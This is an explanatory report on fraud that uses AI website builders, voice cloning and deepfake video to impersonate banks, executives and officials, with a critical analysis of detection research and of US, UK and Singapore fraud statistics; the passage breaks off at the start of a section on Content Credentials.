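*Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes how fraudsters used Lovable, an AI website builder, in 2025. From February 2025, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses as threats each month. One campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Its Lovable page showed only a simple sum, like those websites use to block bots. People who solved it were taken to a fake Microsoft login page run with Tycoon, a phishing kit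 that criminals rent.

Most of the bank impersonations that Proofpoint found also used Lovable only for an entrance page. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected two phishing pages made with an AI builder in May 2025, and both linked to separate sites that stole the login details. In these cases the builder mainly provided a quick, free page on a service that many honest people use.

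A fake site for the delivery company UPS collected personal information, card details and text-message codes, and sent them to a Telegram channel directly from the Lovable app. Nearly 3,500 messages directed people to it in June 2025. Anyone on Lovable could copy the project and change the branding, so other fraudsters could reuse it. Lovable removed it after Proofpoint reported it, and in July 2025 began checking projects as users build them and scanning published ones every day.

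The available counts suggest rapid growth. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* reports that abuse reports received by one builder rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 a month by October. On a second platform, attacks using AI tools rose over roughly a year from about 10 a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) says Netcraft also counted 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands.

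Netcraft sells takedown services, and it doesn't compare these numbers with the growth of the builders. If a platform's users and abuse reports both increase tenfold, the share of dishonest users may not have changed. The total of 100,000 also depends on recognising AI-made pages, which Netcraft admits is "not an exact science". Two clues are a free web address from the builder and text that the model left in the page, sometimes including a warning about phishing. Fraudsters who remove this text and publish the page at their own address leave neither clue, so the count probably misses some sites.

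According to Netcraft, fraudsters are better off with a builder than a rented kit, because a free account leaves no payments for the police to trace. But the Tycoon campaign and the Outsider instructions show fraudsters using AI and rented kits together. This makes sense if they want one-time codes as well as passwords, since the kit is already set up to capture them. In September 2026, the threat intelligence company KELA (2026) still described "AI-assisted phishing services" as emergent.

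Netcraft's median time to take down a fake site is 33 minutes. Fast removal limits how many people visit each copy, but it does less to discourage a fraudster who can make another within minutes for almost nothing.

Better copies also make the old advice to look for mistakes on the page less useful. In *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (February 2026), the security company Malwarebytes described a lookalike of its own website made with an AI tool from Vercel. Okta, which makes login software, argues that organisations can no longer rely on teaching people to spot imperfect imitations, and recommends logins that work only at the genuine web address. Password managers already offer some of this protection because they don't fill in passwords on phishing sites, as Trend Micro points out.

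### Are small banks now a target?

Large banks have always been convenient to impersonate, because a fraudster who sends texts at random doesn't know where the recipients bank. Suppose one adult in ten has an account with a large bank and one in 10,000 with a small one. Then 10,000 random texts would reach about 1,000 customers of the large bank and one customer of the small bank, so few people would bother to build a template for the small bank.

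AI could make it easier to copy the websites of obscure institutions and to find their customers. Netcraft says fraudsters increasingly copy the login pages of little-known services such as human resources software and benefits portals. In a 2026 *U.S. News* story carried by WTOP, fraud experts say that scammers use AI agents to search leaked data and public documents for customers of a particular bank. Help with finding customers probably matters more, because even a perfect copy of a small bank's website is useless if nobody who receives the link banks there.

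The evidence that fraudsters have shifted to small banks is weak. The most striking figure comes from Refine Intelligence, which sells fraud-prevention software to banks. Its chief executive, Uri Rivner, said that attacks on the banks it tracked rose 1,700% on one day in mid-February 2026, and that half of the targeted banks had less than $3 billion in assets. A 1,700% rise means 18 times the usual number of attacks, but the story doesn't include the usual number. The attacks were phone calls, so the figure is of little use for judging how common copied websites are. One official told Rivner that callers had asked customers for sensitive information, supposedly to help move them to the bank's new website. The bank was in fact changing its website at the time.

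Scott Anchin of the Independent Community Bankers of America, the small banks' trade association, wasn't familiar with the surge, though he said it wouldn't surprise him. The same story cites a survey by Alloy, another vendor, in which over 70% of smaller lenders, such as community banks and credit unions, said fraud had risen in 2025. The share was 52% a year earlier, and it was lower among big banks. But the survey covers all kinds of fraud, so a bank can report an increase even if fraudsters impersonate it no more often than before.

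The best independent data are older and suggest a less dramatic change. Ousat and colleagues collected 186 kits that imitated banks and 112 that imitated credit unions, which are member-owned lenders and mostly small. Credit unions therefore made up 38% of the two groups combined, and the collection ended in March 2023, before AI website builders were common. Some credit unions are large, and a count of kits doesn't measure how many people each one reached, but fraudsters evidently found small lenders worth copying before AI made it easy. Measuring a shift since then would require a similar count of recent fakes.

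Ji and colleagues chose only famous brands, so their results don't show how well models copy lesser-known ones. They worried that a poor copy of a lesser-known brand might only mean that the models had seen little of it in training. If so, a model working from memory would probably make a poor copy of a small bank's login page, but a generator like Darcula's, which starts from the live website, wouldn't have that problem.

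## Cloned voices and video of officials and executives

A copied website imitates a whole institution, but a fraudster on a phone or video call has to pass for one of its people, whose voice or face the target may know. This used to require a good mimic or a target who had never met the real person. Software can now imitate the person's voice and, less reliably, their face.

### How a voice clone is made

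*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines how voice cloning works. A neural network called an encoder converts a recording of someone's speech into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds but not the words spoken. A second network, the decoder, generates new speech to match those numbers. It can start from written text or from a recording of someone else, in which case it keeps the words and changes the voice.

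A voice can be cloned from a very short sample. The same article cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough for an 85% match with the original speaker, though the figure depends on how the experimenters scored a match. Samples of senior bankers' and ministers' voices are usually easy to find, because interviews, conference talks and company videos are often online, as Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) points out.

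Speaker representations also let software compare voices. If a and b are the lists of numbers for two recordings, their cosine similarity is

c = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, and lower when the voices are less alike. Some banks use such software to identify customers on the phone. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) think such a system would probably accept a clone as the customer. Neither software nor people can therefore rely on a voice alone to confirm who is speaking.

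### Recorded and live video

A fraudster can retouch a prerecorded video until it looks right, but can't use it to answer an unexpected question. Live face replacement makes this possible. The software finds the fraudster's face in each webcam frame and puts another person's face over it, while keeping the fraudster's expressions and head movements. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), this can now work from a single public photograph on a consumer graphics card.

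Replacing a face in live video leaves no time for retouching, so the picture may flicker or show faults around the edge of the replaced area. The face can also lose its likeness when the head turns far, or break up when something passes in front of it.

Live face replacement also adds a delay. Firc and colleagues recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 and behind a live fake face in 72. Software prompted them to perform random actions, such as turning their head or covering their mouth, and timed how long they took. The median was 3.1 seconds for genuine sessions, and 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-replacement programs. All six volunteers were slower behind a fake face, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds. Software can use this difference if it has a normal time for comparison, but a person on an ordinary video call would probably blame the connection.

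*DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) proposes another way to detect a fake, by tracking where on the screen the other person is looking. People's gaze follows patterns during a conversation, and the paper argues that a fake doesn't reproduce them. This too is a task for software, since few people could track someone's gaze while talking.

### Fake executives

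In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million. The employee had been suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but was then invited to a video conference where fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues appeared, and the fake finance chief seemed to confirm the request. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people beforehand and added synthetic voices, so the employee probably watched prepared clips. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

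The secret deal and the order from a superior were old tricks. But the video seems to have helped persuade the employee, because he or she doubted the written message and paid after the call.

A larger fraud followed in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Two details reported by Il Post made the request plausible. The message mentioned technical problems that prevented Intesa from acting itself, and the sum, close to €100 million, was normal for such a deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

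Molesini then got a phone call in the voice of a lawyer he knew personally, the head of A&O Shearman's Italian branch. Emails that seemed to come from the firm contained the account details. Molesini had the finance department transfer €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

The lawyer's voice is the only part reported to be synthetic. The fraudsters could have written the message and the emails without AI, though they needed to know how the two banks worked together and which lawyer Molesini would trust. The call must also have seemed to confirm the message independently, although the same people were behind both. The public evidence for cloning is second-hand. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources, and Il Post relies on an account of the investigation in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*.

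Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026), Fideuram got more than €40 million blocked in China, and a court order in May froze another €13 million in Portugal. Reuters reports that Fideuram recovered roughly €53 million and that €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The missing money passed through a network of overseas accounts and into cryptocurrency. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation.

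The public learned of the fraud only in September, seven months after it happened. By then Milan prosecutors were investigating two more cases of voice cloning at banks, which they haven't linked to Fideuram or to each other. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million of transactions in May 2026. The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. In the other, a smaller bank lost about €2 million. Banks have little reason to publicise such losses, so there may well be other cases.

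### Fake officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the recipients were current or former officials or their contacts. The impostors built rapport and then sent a link, supposedly to continue the conversation on another messaging app, which could give them access to the target's account. With that access, they could find other officials' contact details and send messages from the target's real account. Cloned voices suit voice messages because the fraudster can prepare the message in advance and doesn't have to reply in real time.

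In December 2025 the FBI added that the activity went back to 2023 and that the impostors had posed as White House officials, cabinet officials and members of Congress. Some had asked their targets to send money abroad. The FBI gave no total for the losses, which would be hard to calculate in cases where the impostors sought access to an account.

In early 2025, fraudsters cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and phoned some of the country's best-known business people. One of them, Massimo Moratti, sent nearly €1 million to an overseas account, though Reuters reports that he did not lose it permanently. The callers said that the government needed the money to free kidnapped journalists and that the Bank of Italy would repay it. They therefore used the central bank's authority without faking any communication from it. The ransom story also explained why a minister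 would want money quickly and in secret. Crosetto made the calls public after hearing from people who had received them.

Cloning an official's voice is cheap. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the recording earned $150 and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The call was meant to interfere with an election, but the service would cost the same if used for fraud.

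### Can listeners tell?

Barrington and colleagues also tested how well people recognise cloned voices. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers and recruited 604 listeners. About half the listeners heard one clip at a time and labelled each as real or AI-generated. Half the clips were clones, so guessing would have scored 50%. The listeners correctly labelled 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

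The other listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. This is closer to Molesini's situation, since he had to compare a voice on the phone with one he remembered. Tang and Groh asked 1,290 listeners the same question, using recordings and clones of 100 public figures. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be two different people in 41% of responses.

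This is a weaker defence than it sounds, because listeners also answered "different" in 31% of responses when both clips were real and came from different recordings of one speaker. The table shows how often listeners in the two experiments answered "same person".

| Pair of clips | Public figures, 1,290 listeners (mean) | Ordinary speakers, 304 listeners (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One speaker, both clips real | 69% | 100% |
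| One speaker, one clip a clone | 59% | 83% |
| Two similar speakers, both clips real | 26% | 11% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the likelihood ratio of "it sounds like him" when the alternative is a clone, which is about 1.2 in both experiments. Dividing the first row by the third gives the ratio when the alternative is another person with a similar voice, which is 2.7 in one experiment and 9 in the other. This gap may be because the public figures' clips came from different interviews and so varied more. In both experiments, a familiar-sounding voice is very weak evidence against a clone. A listener who started at even odds should be only about 55% confident that the voice is real rather than cloned.

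Neither experiment used the kind of thing a fraudster says. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. People had read eight of them, and AI voices had read the other eight from the same scripts. Listeners labelled only 37.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. But the recordings came from just two human readers and two AI voices, so one unnatural-sounding reader could account for much of the result, and it doesn't show that people are systematically wrong. The AI voices were also generic, not cloned. Listeners said they relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI versions also had.

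*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fake voices. Hearing examples beforehand improved their detection only slightly.

Listeners might detect a clone more easily if they know the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners had never heard the voices before, and that people remember the voice of a partner or close friend much better. Even in the public-figure experiment, listeners failed to identify the first speaker in 78% of trials. But knowing the lawyer didn't protect Molesini. People may know a business contact's voice well enough to trust it but not well enough to check whether it's real.

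### Why an unexpected call is harder

People would probably do worse on a real scam call than in most of these tests. In Barrington and colleagues' real-or-AI test, listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic and had nothing else to think about. Someone who answers a scam call gets no such warning and has to deal with a supposed emergency at the same time. An ordinary phone line also carries only frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which may hide some faults in a clone and lets the listener blame others on the connection.

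Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls despite expressing suspicion, so noticing that something is wrong may not be enough to protect them. At Fideuram, the call also confirmed a request that Molesini had already received in writing, so he had less reason to question the voice.

False alarms are a problem for listeners as well as email filters. If ten calls in every 1,000 were clones, a listener with the error rates from the real-or-AI test would catch six but also suspect 323 of the 990 genuine callers. Because these suspicions would nearly always be wrong, most people would soon learn to ignore them.

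Someone who answers a real call has some advantages over a test participant. The call usually lasts longer than the test clips, which averaged about five seconds, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately. They can also ask something only the real caller would know, or hang up and call back on a number they already have.

### What software detectors achieve

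On clean recordings, the best audio deepfake detectors are now far better than people. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the October 2026 results of a leaderboard run by the company Podonos, which tests 28 detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them synthetic. The two best detectors each made three mistakes, an accuracy of 99.93%. The worst scored 48%, and most of the publicly downloadable detectors did little better than guessing.

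Some commercial detectors also did badly. Hive's missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips. Reality Defender's missed few but flagged 53.7% of the real speech as fake, so a bank that relied on it would reject more than half of its genuine callers.

The top scores call for caution for several reasons. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which makes both of the leading detectors. Podonos keeps the correct answers secret, but most vendors run their own software and send in the results. They also see their score before deciding whether to publish it. The real speech comes from well-known public collections, which developers may have used in training. Podonos has also prepared versions of the clips that sound like phone calls, but has not published results for them.

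Cloned voices could be much harder to detect over the phone. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested two simple detectors on speech that had gone through telephone-style compression. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among genuine clips. Compression raised the rate from 9.5% to 23.5% for a detector that used 36 acoustic features. For one that used only the four most stable features, the rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but this left it barely more accurate than the first on compressed speech. The leading commercial detectors are much more sophisticated and may cope better.

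Compression can also make genuine speech look fake. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI-based compression methods, at low data rates, mainly caused detectors to fail on real voices. With a third method, more of the failures were on synthetic voices. The type of connection can therefore affect whether a detector is more likely to miss fakes or reject real voices.

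*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), the broadest test outside the laboratory, collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video, in 52 languages. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of freely available detectors was 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and human forensic analysts still outperformed them. The leaderboard suggests that audio detectors have improved since then, though its clips are much cleaner.

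Detectors have also performed poorly in tests on faces. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 fake images, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.6. Ordinary image compression made the results worse. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors from universities and government bodies on political fakes from social media. Both groups had low accuracy, and the government detectors were less accurate than the university ones.

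For live video, provoking faults seems to work better than waiting for them. Firc and colleagues used a detector that had not been trained on either of the two face-replacement programs in their test. Its AUC was 0.88 when people sat still and 0.99 when it averaged over a series of random actions. Their complete system missed two of the 72 fake sessions and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones.

With one of the programs, the fake was harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they sat still, possibly because the program had a feature for handling objects in front of the face. The common advice to make a caller pass a hand across their face may therefore be out of date. All of these figures are rough, though, because there were only six volunteers.

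Speaker recognition software isn't an easy solution. Tang and Groh found that when the software rated a clone and a real recording as equally and highly similar to the real speaker, listeners were less likely to agree with the rating for the clone. They suggest training the software on human judgements so that it flags clones a person would notice. This could help on automated phone lines, where nobody is listening, but the software would still miss clones that fool people.

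A detector also works only on the calls it monitors. A bank can screen calls to its customer service line, but the fraudsters in Milan phoned a bank's chairman, and those in Hong Kong invited an employee to a meeting they had set up. Catching them would have required a detector on the target's own phone or computer. Barrington and colleagues note that monitoring every phone and video call would raise privacy concerns.

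## How much of the loss can be put down to AI

People and software both have trouble recognising a cloned voice, so fraud victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Official statistics show that impostors take billions of dollars a year, but because the statistics depend on what victims report, they support only a very rough estimate of AI's share.

### What the American totals count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the largest total, $20.877 billion in losses from 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The complaints cover all kinds of internet crime, including extortion and undelivered goods. Government impersonation has its own category, but impersonation of banks and companies doesn't, so those cases are spread across several others, such as technical support fraud and phishing.

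Consumers reported to the FTC that they lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, including $3.5 billion to impostors. Of the impostor losses, nearly $1 billion went to fake businesses, most often banks, about $920 million to fake government bodies, and the other $1.6 billion or so to other kinds of impostors. Impostor losses rose nearly 20% from 2024. News stories often repeat that they have nearly tripled, which is the rise since 2020.

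| Reported in the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI: losses to all internet crime | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| FBI: government impersonation, complaints | 17,367 | 32,424 | +87% |
| FBI: government impersonation, losses | $406 million | $798 million | +97% |
| FTC: losses to all fraud | about $13 billion | about $16 billion | +25% |
| FTC: losses to fake businesses | $866 million | nearly $1 billion | about +15% |
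| FTC: losses to fake government bodies | $789 million | about $920 million | +17% |

The two agencies' totals can't be added because a victim may report to both. Their trends also differ. Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled in the FBI's figures, but grew more slowly than total fraud losses in the FTC's. Both agencies cover the same country and year, so at least part of the difference must come from who reports to each agency and how it classifies the reports.

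Most of the rise in the FBI's figure comes from an increase in complaints. The average loss per complaint rose only slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600. At the 2024 average, the later year's 32,424 complaints would have come to $757 million, so the extra complaints account for about nine-tenths of the increase. This is some evidence against better fakes having greatly increased the loss per victim. It doesn't rule out that AI helped fraudsters reach or convince more people.

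The average loss per complaint can also be misleading. According to Quartz, about four in five people who reported an impostor to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. If roughly 200,000 people lost a total of $3.5 billion, their mean loss was about $17,500, or 25 times the median. A small number of very large losses therefore makes up most of the total.

### Complaints that mention AI

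In 2025 the FBI began tagging complaints that contain "a reference to artificial intelligence". It tagged 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The table compares the four categories closest to institutional impersonation with investment fraud. One of the four is business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier, or break into a real email account, to get a payment sent to them.

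| FBI category, 2025 | Complaints | Share mentioning AI | Losses | Share mentioning AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 0.8% | $798 million | 0.9% |
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | 1.2% | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 0.4% | $216 million | 4.8% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
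| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up $632 million of the $893 million, or 71%. Some of it involves impersonation, such as fake videos of chief executives recommending a share. But in the four categories closer to this subject, complaints that mention AI account for $67 million of $6.2 billion, or about 1.1%. These shares may be slightly low, because the FBI's breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 tagged complaints.

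Investment fraud also explains why AI's share of losses is about twice its share of complaints. The average loss is about $39,900 in complaints that mention AI and $20,700 in all complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100, so there is little sign that AI increases the average loss from a given type of fraud.

Business email compromise may be an exception. The 135 complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the whole category. But these complaints total only $30 million, so one more fraud the size of Arup's $25 million loss in Hong Kong would nearly double the average.

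### Why the AI tag is unreliable

The tag misses cases because victims can't see how a fraudster wrote an email or translated a chat. AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?* cites a 2025 Columbia University study in which AI tools had generated half of all spam emails. Spam includes a lot of ordinary advertising, but if the share in phishing is similar, the 0.4% of phishing complaints that mention AI greatly understates its use.

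The FBI also believes its figure is too low. It argues that the gap between the $632 million and total investment fraud losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap can't show this, because it would also exist if most investment frauds used no AI.

The tag can also include cases where the fraudsters didn't use AI. Under the FBI's definition, a complaint about a bogus fund that promised profits from "AI trading" would count, even if people wrote all of the sales pitch. This could be one reason investment fraud is so prominent in the AI figures.

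Other victims may suspect AI wrongly. AARP reports that Ron O'Brien, a communications executive, applied for a job at a real medical device company in 2025 and got a series of interviews with impostors. He decided the voice on the phone was a bot because it was so responsive, and said, "I kept looking for mistakes, but there were none." He may well have been right, but a competent human interviewer would also fit that description.

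A little algebra shows how much these errors matter. Let a be the true share of frauds that used AI, s the share of those in which the victim mentions AI, and f the share of other frauds in which the victim mentions it anyway. The share of complaints that mention AI is then

p = s × a + f × (1 − a)

which gives

a = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the FBI's data, 2.2% of complaints mention AI. If victims mention AI in 5% of the frauds that used it and in 0.5% of those that didn't, then about 38% of frauds used AI. If those rates are 50% and 1% instead, about 2.4% did. Nobody has measured either rate for fraud complaints, so the FBI's figure is compatible with AI being rare or common in fraud.

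Asking every victim whether the fraudster used AI wouldn't solve the problem. In the listening test by Barrington and colleagues, people mistook 33% of real voices for AI. Victims with the same error rate would report AI in a third of phone frauds even if no fraudster had used it.

### The 20-fold rise

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab analysed 531,000 fraud reports from AARP, an American organisation for older people, and the Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about businesses. According to AARP, scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025. Lisa Reppell, a co-author of the analysis, said the increase matches the arrival of AI.

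The rise in reports mentioning AI also coincides with the arrival of news about AI, which would make victims more likely to suspect it. If the use of AI rose fivefold and victims became four times as likely to mention it, such reports would rise 20-fold. A large multiple is also easier to reach from a small starting number, and AARP's article doesn't give the number for 2023.

*Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) found a smaller rise over the same years. Among the 124,397 posts about scams it analyzed, the share related to AI grew almost fourfold, from 7.8% in 2023 to 29.7% in 2025. This share, too, measures what people write about. The 2025 figure is 13 times the FBI's, which suggests that the result depends heavily on where people write and what counts as a mention.

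Fraud-prevention companies have produced similarly high estimates. Haywood Talcove of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which works with US agencies against fraud, told The Washington Times (2025) that about one in three major digital scams now involved AI. Such a company may see cases that victims don't recognise, but it also benefits when its customers worry about AI.

Another result from the Microsoft analysis doesn't depend on anyone recognising AI. Impostors of all kinds accounted for half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025. About 20,400 of those reports concerned fake businesses or government bodies, 29 times as many as the 700 that concerned fake relatives, even though the cloned voice of a grandchild in trouble gets a lot of attention.

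### Other explanations for the trend

Winters (2026) testified to the US Senate in July 2026 that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available at the end of 2023. The FBI's totals were already growing quickly before then. They rose about 2.5 times between 2020 and 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion. Between 2023 and 2025 they rose 1.7 times, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. The later increase is larger in dollars, but the growth rate shows no jump when the new tools arrived.

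GovExec (2026) linked the near-doubling of government impersonation complaints to a wider surge driven by AI voice and messaging tools. Only 260 of the 2025 complaints in that category mention AI. Even if all 260 were additional cases, they would make up less than 2% of the increase of 15,057. The AI tag is too unreliable to rule out a larger role for AI, but these figures don't support the claim that AI drove the rise.

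The FTC partly blames texts about overdue road tolls for the 40% rise in reports to the FTC of government impostors, but it didn't say how much of the rise came from them. These texts need no cloned voice or video, and a fraudster can send the same two sentences to everyone. Some senders may use AI to write the text or build the payment page, but phishing kits already supplied templates for both. Losses to government impostors rose only 17%, so the average loss per report fell by about a sixth. This would be expected if many of the new reports came from people who had received a text and paid nothing.

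Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, or from 1% of the total to 25%. Fraudsters are unlikely to have changed their targets that much, so a large part of the shift probably comes from a change in how people file complaints or how the FBI classifies them.

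Fraudsters in other countries have the same AI tools, but the trends there are different. The banking trade body UK Finance (2026) reports that impersonation of banks, police and other organisations fell again in the UK in 2025, with cases down 11% and losses down 12%. British losses to investment fraud rose 40% that year. These figures cover only frauds in which the victim made the payment, so they would exclude cases in which a fraudster stole a password and emptied the account.

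In Singapore, scam cases fell 27.6% in 2025 and losses fell 17.9%, to S$913 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. But cases of government official impersonation rose from 1,504 to 3,363, and losses from them rose from S$151 million to S$243 million, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). The average loss per impersonation case fell 28%, to about S$72,000.

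Better AI could have contributed to the rise in Singapore, but it can't by itself explain why a similar fraud declined in Britain. Countermeasures are one possible reason for such differences. Singapore's scam losses fell by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) partly attributes this to orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation.

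Fraud can also grow simply because people make more payments online. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers British payments that customers start from the app or website of a company other than their bank. Banks gave the organisation anecdotal reports that fraud on these payments was growing broadly in line with their volume and becoming more sophisticated without "changing fundamentally".

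### What data would separate AI from other causes

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes the number of opportunities for harm, how often harm follows and how often people report it. For impersonation, this can be written as

reported cases = fake contacts × share that succeed × share of victims who report

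AI could increase the number of fraud attempts by making messages easier to write and translate, and the share that succeed by making them more convincing. Publicity about AI scams could increase the share of fraud that victims report, even if the fraud itself doesn't change. To separate these effects, researchers would need phone networks and email providers to supply counts of fake calls and messages, including those they block. They would also need a yearly survey that asks a random sample of people the same questions about fake contacts and losses, whether or not they reported them.

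To find out how often fraudsters use AI, investigators could draw a random sample of complaints and check the recordings, seized devices and AI developers' account records for each. Comparing the results with what the victims wrote would provide the missing values of s and f. OpenAI's investigations can't provide a percentage because the operations they cover aren't a random sample.

Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice security company Pindrop, told AARP that his team had listened in on a West African scam call centre for years, and that in 2024 AI voices replaced 12 employees whose voices the team knew. This is better evidence of AI use than a victim's impression, but it concerns only one call centre and comes from a company that sells protection against such voices.

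Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would overstate AI's contribution, because many of them would have succeeded anyway. Let g be the amount that fraudsters took with AI divided by what they would have taken without it. The share of all losses that AI caused is then

share caused by AI = share of losses involving AI × (1 − 1/g)

In the German university experiment, personalised AI emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. If g were also 1.8, AI would have caused about 17% of all losses if it were involved in 38% of them, and about 1% if it were involved in 2.4%. These figures are illustrations, and g could be higher if AI also let fraudsters contact more people, or close to 1 if they had cheap human writers available.

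To estimate g, researchers would need to compare similar operations with and without AI, or the same operation before and after it adopted a tool. Differences between languages might offer a natural test. If AI helps fraudsters mainly by translating, losses adjusted for growth in online payments and changes in reporting should have risen fastest in countries whose languages few fraudsters could write before.

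## Signed and watermarked media

Banks and AI developers can act against fake media without knowing exactly how much of the fraud losses AI causes. A bank can sign its genuine videos and documents with a private key that only it holds, so that people can verify they came from the bank. An AI developer can build a watermark into its model's output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, but the watermark identifies at most the tool that made the file.

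### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and camera makers such as Sony and Nikon.

Suppose a bank publishes a video warning customers about a new scam. Its software first writes statements about the file, such as which camera recorded it, which program edited it and whether AI generated any part of it. C2PA calls these statements assertions.

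The software then ties the statements to this particular file with a hash, a number it calculates from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a number with 256 binary digits, and changing a single pixel produces an entirely different one. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains that the calculation skips the part of the file that holds the record, so adding the record doesn't change the hash.

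Next, the software combines the hashes of the video and the statements into one package, called a claim, and signs it with the bank's private key:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

When a customer receives the video, perhaps from a stranger, the customer's software recalculates the hash. It also checks the signature with the bank's public key, which anyone can have:

hash of the received file = hash in the claim

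Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true

The first check fails if someone has changed the video. The second fails if someone has changed the claim or signed it with a different key.

Neither check establishes whose key it is. The record therefore includes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a named signer. A certificate authority (an organisation that checks identities) signs the certificate, and the customer's software trusts it only if the authority is on a trust list. According to imgkey's *C2PA overview*, the standard leaves it to a separate C2PA Trust List to define who counts as a trusted signer. If every check succeeds, the software can display the signer's name and the file's history.

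### What a valid signature shows

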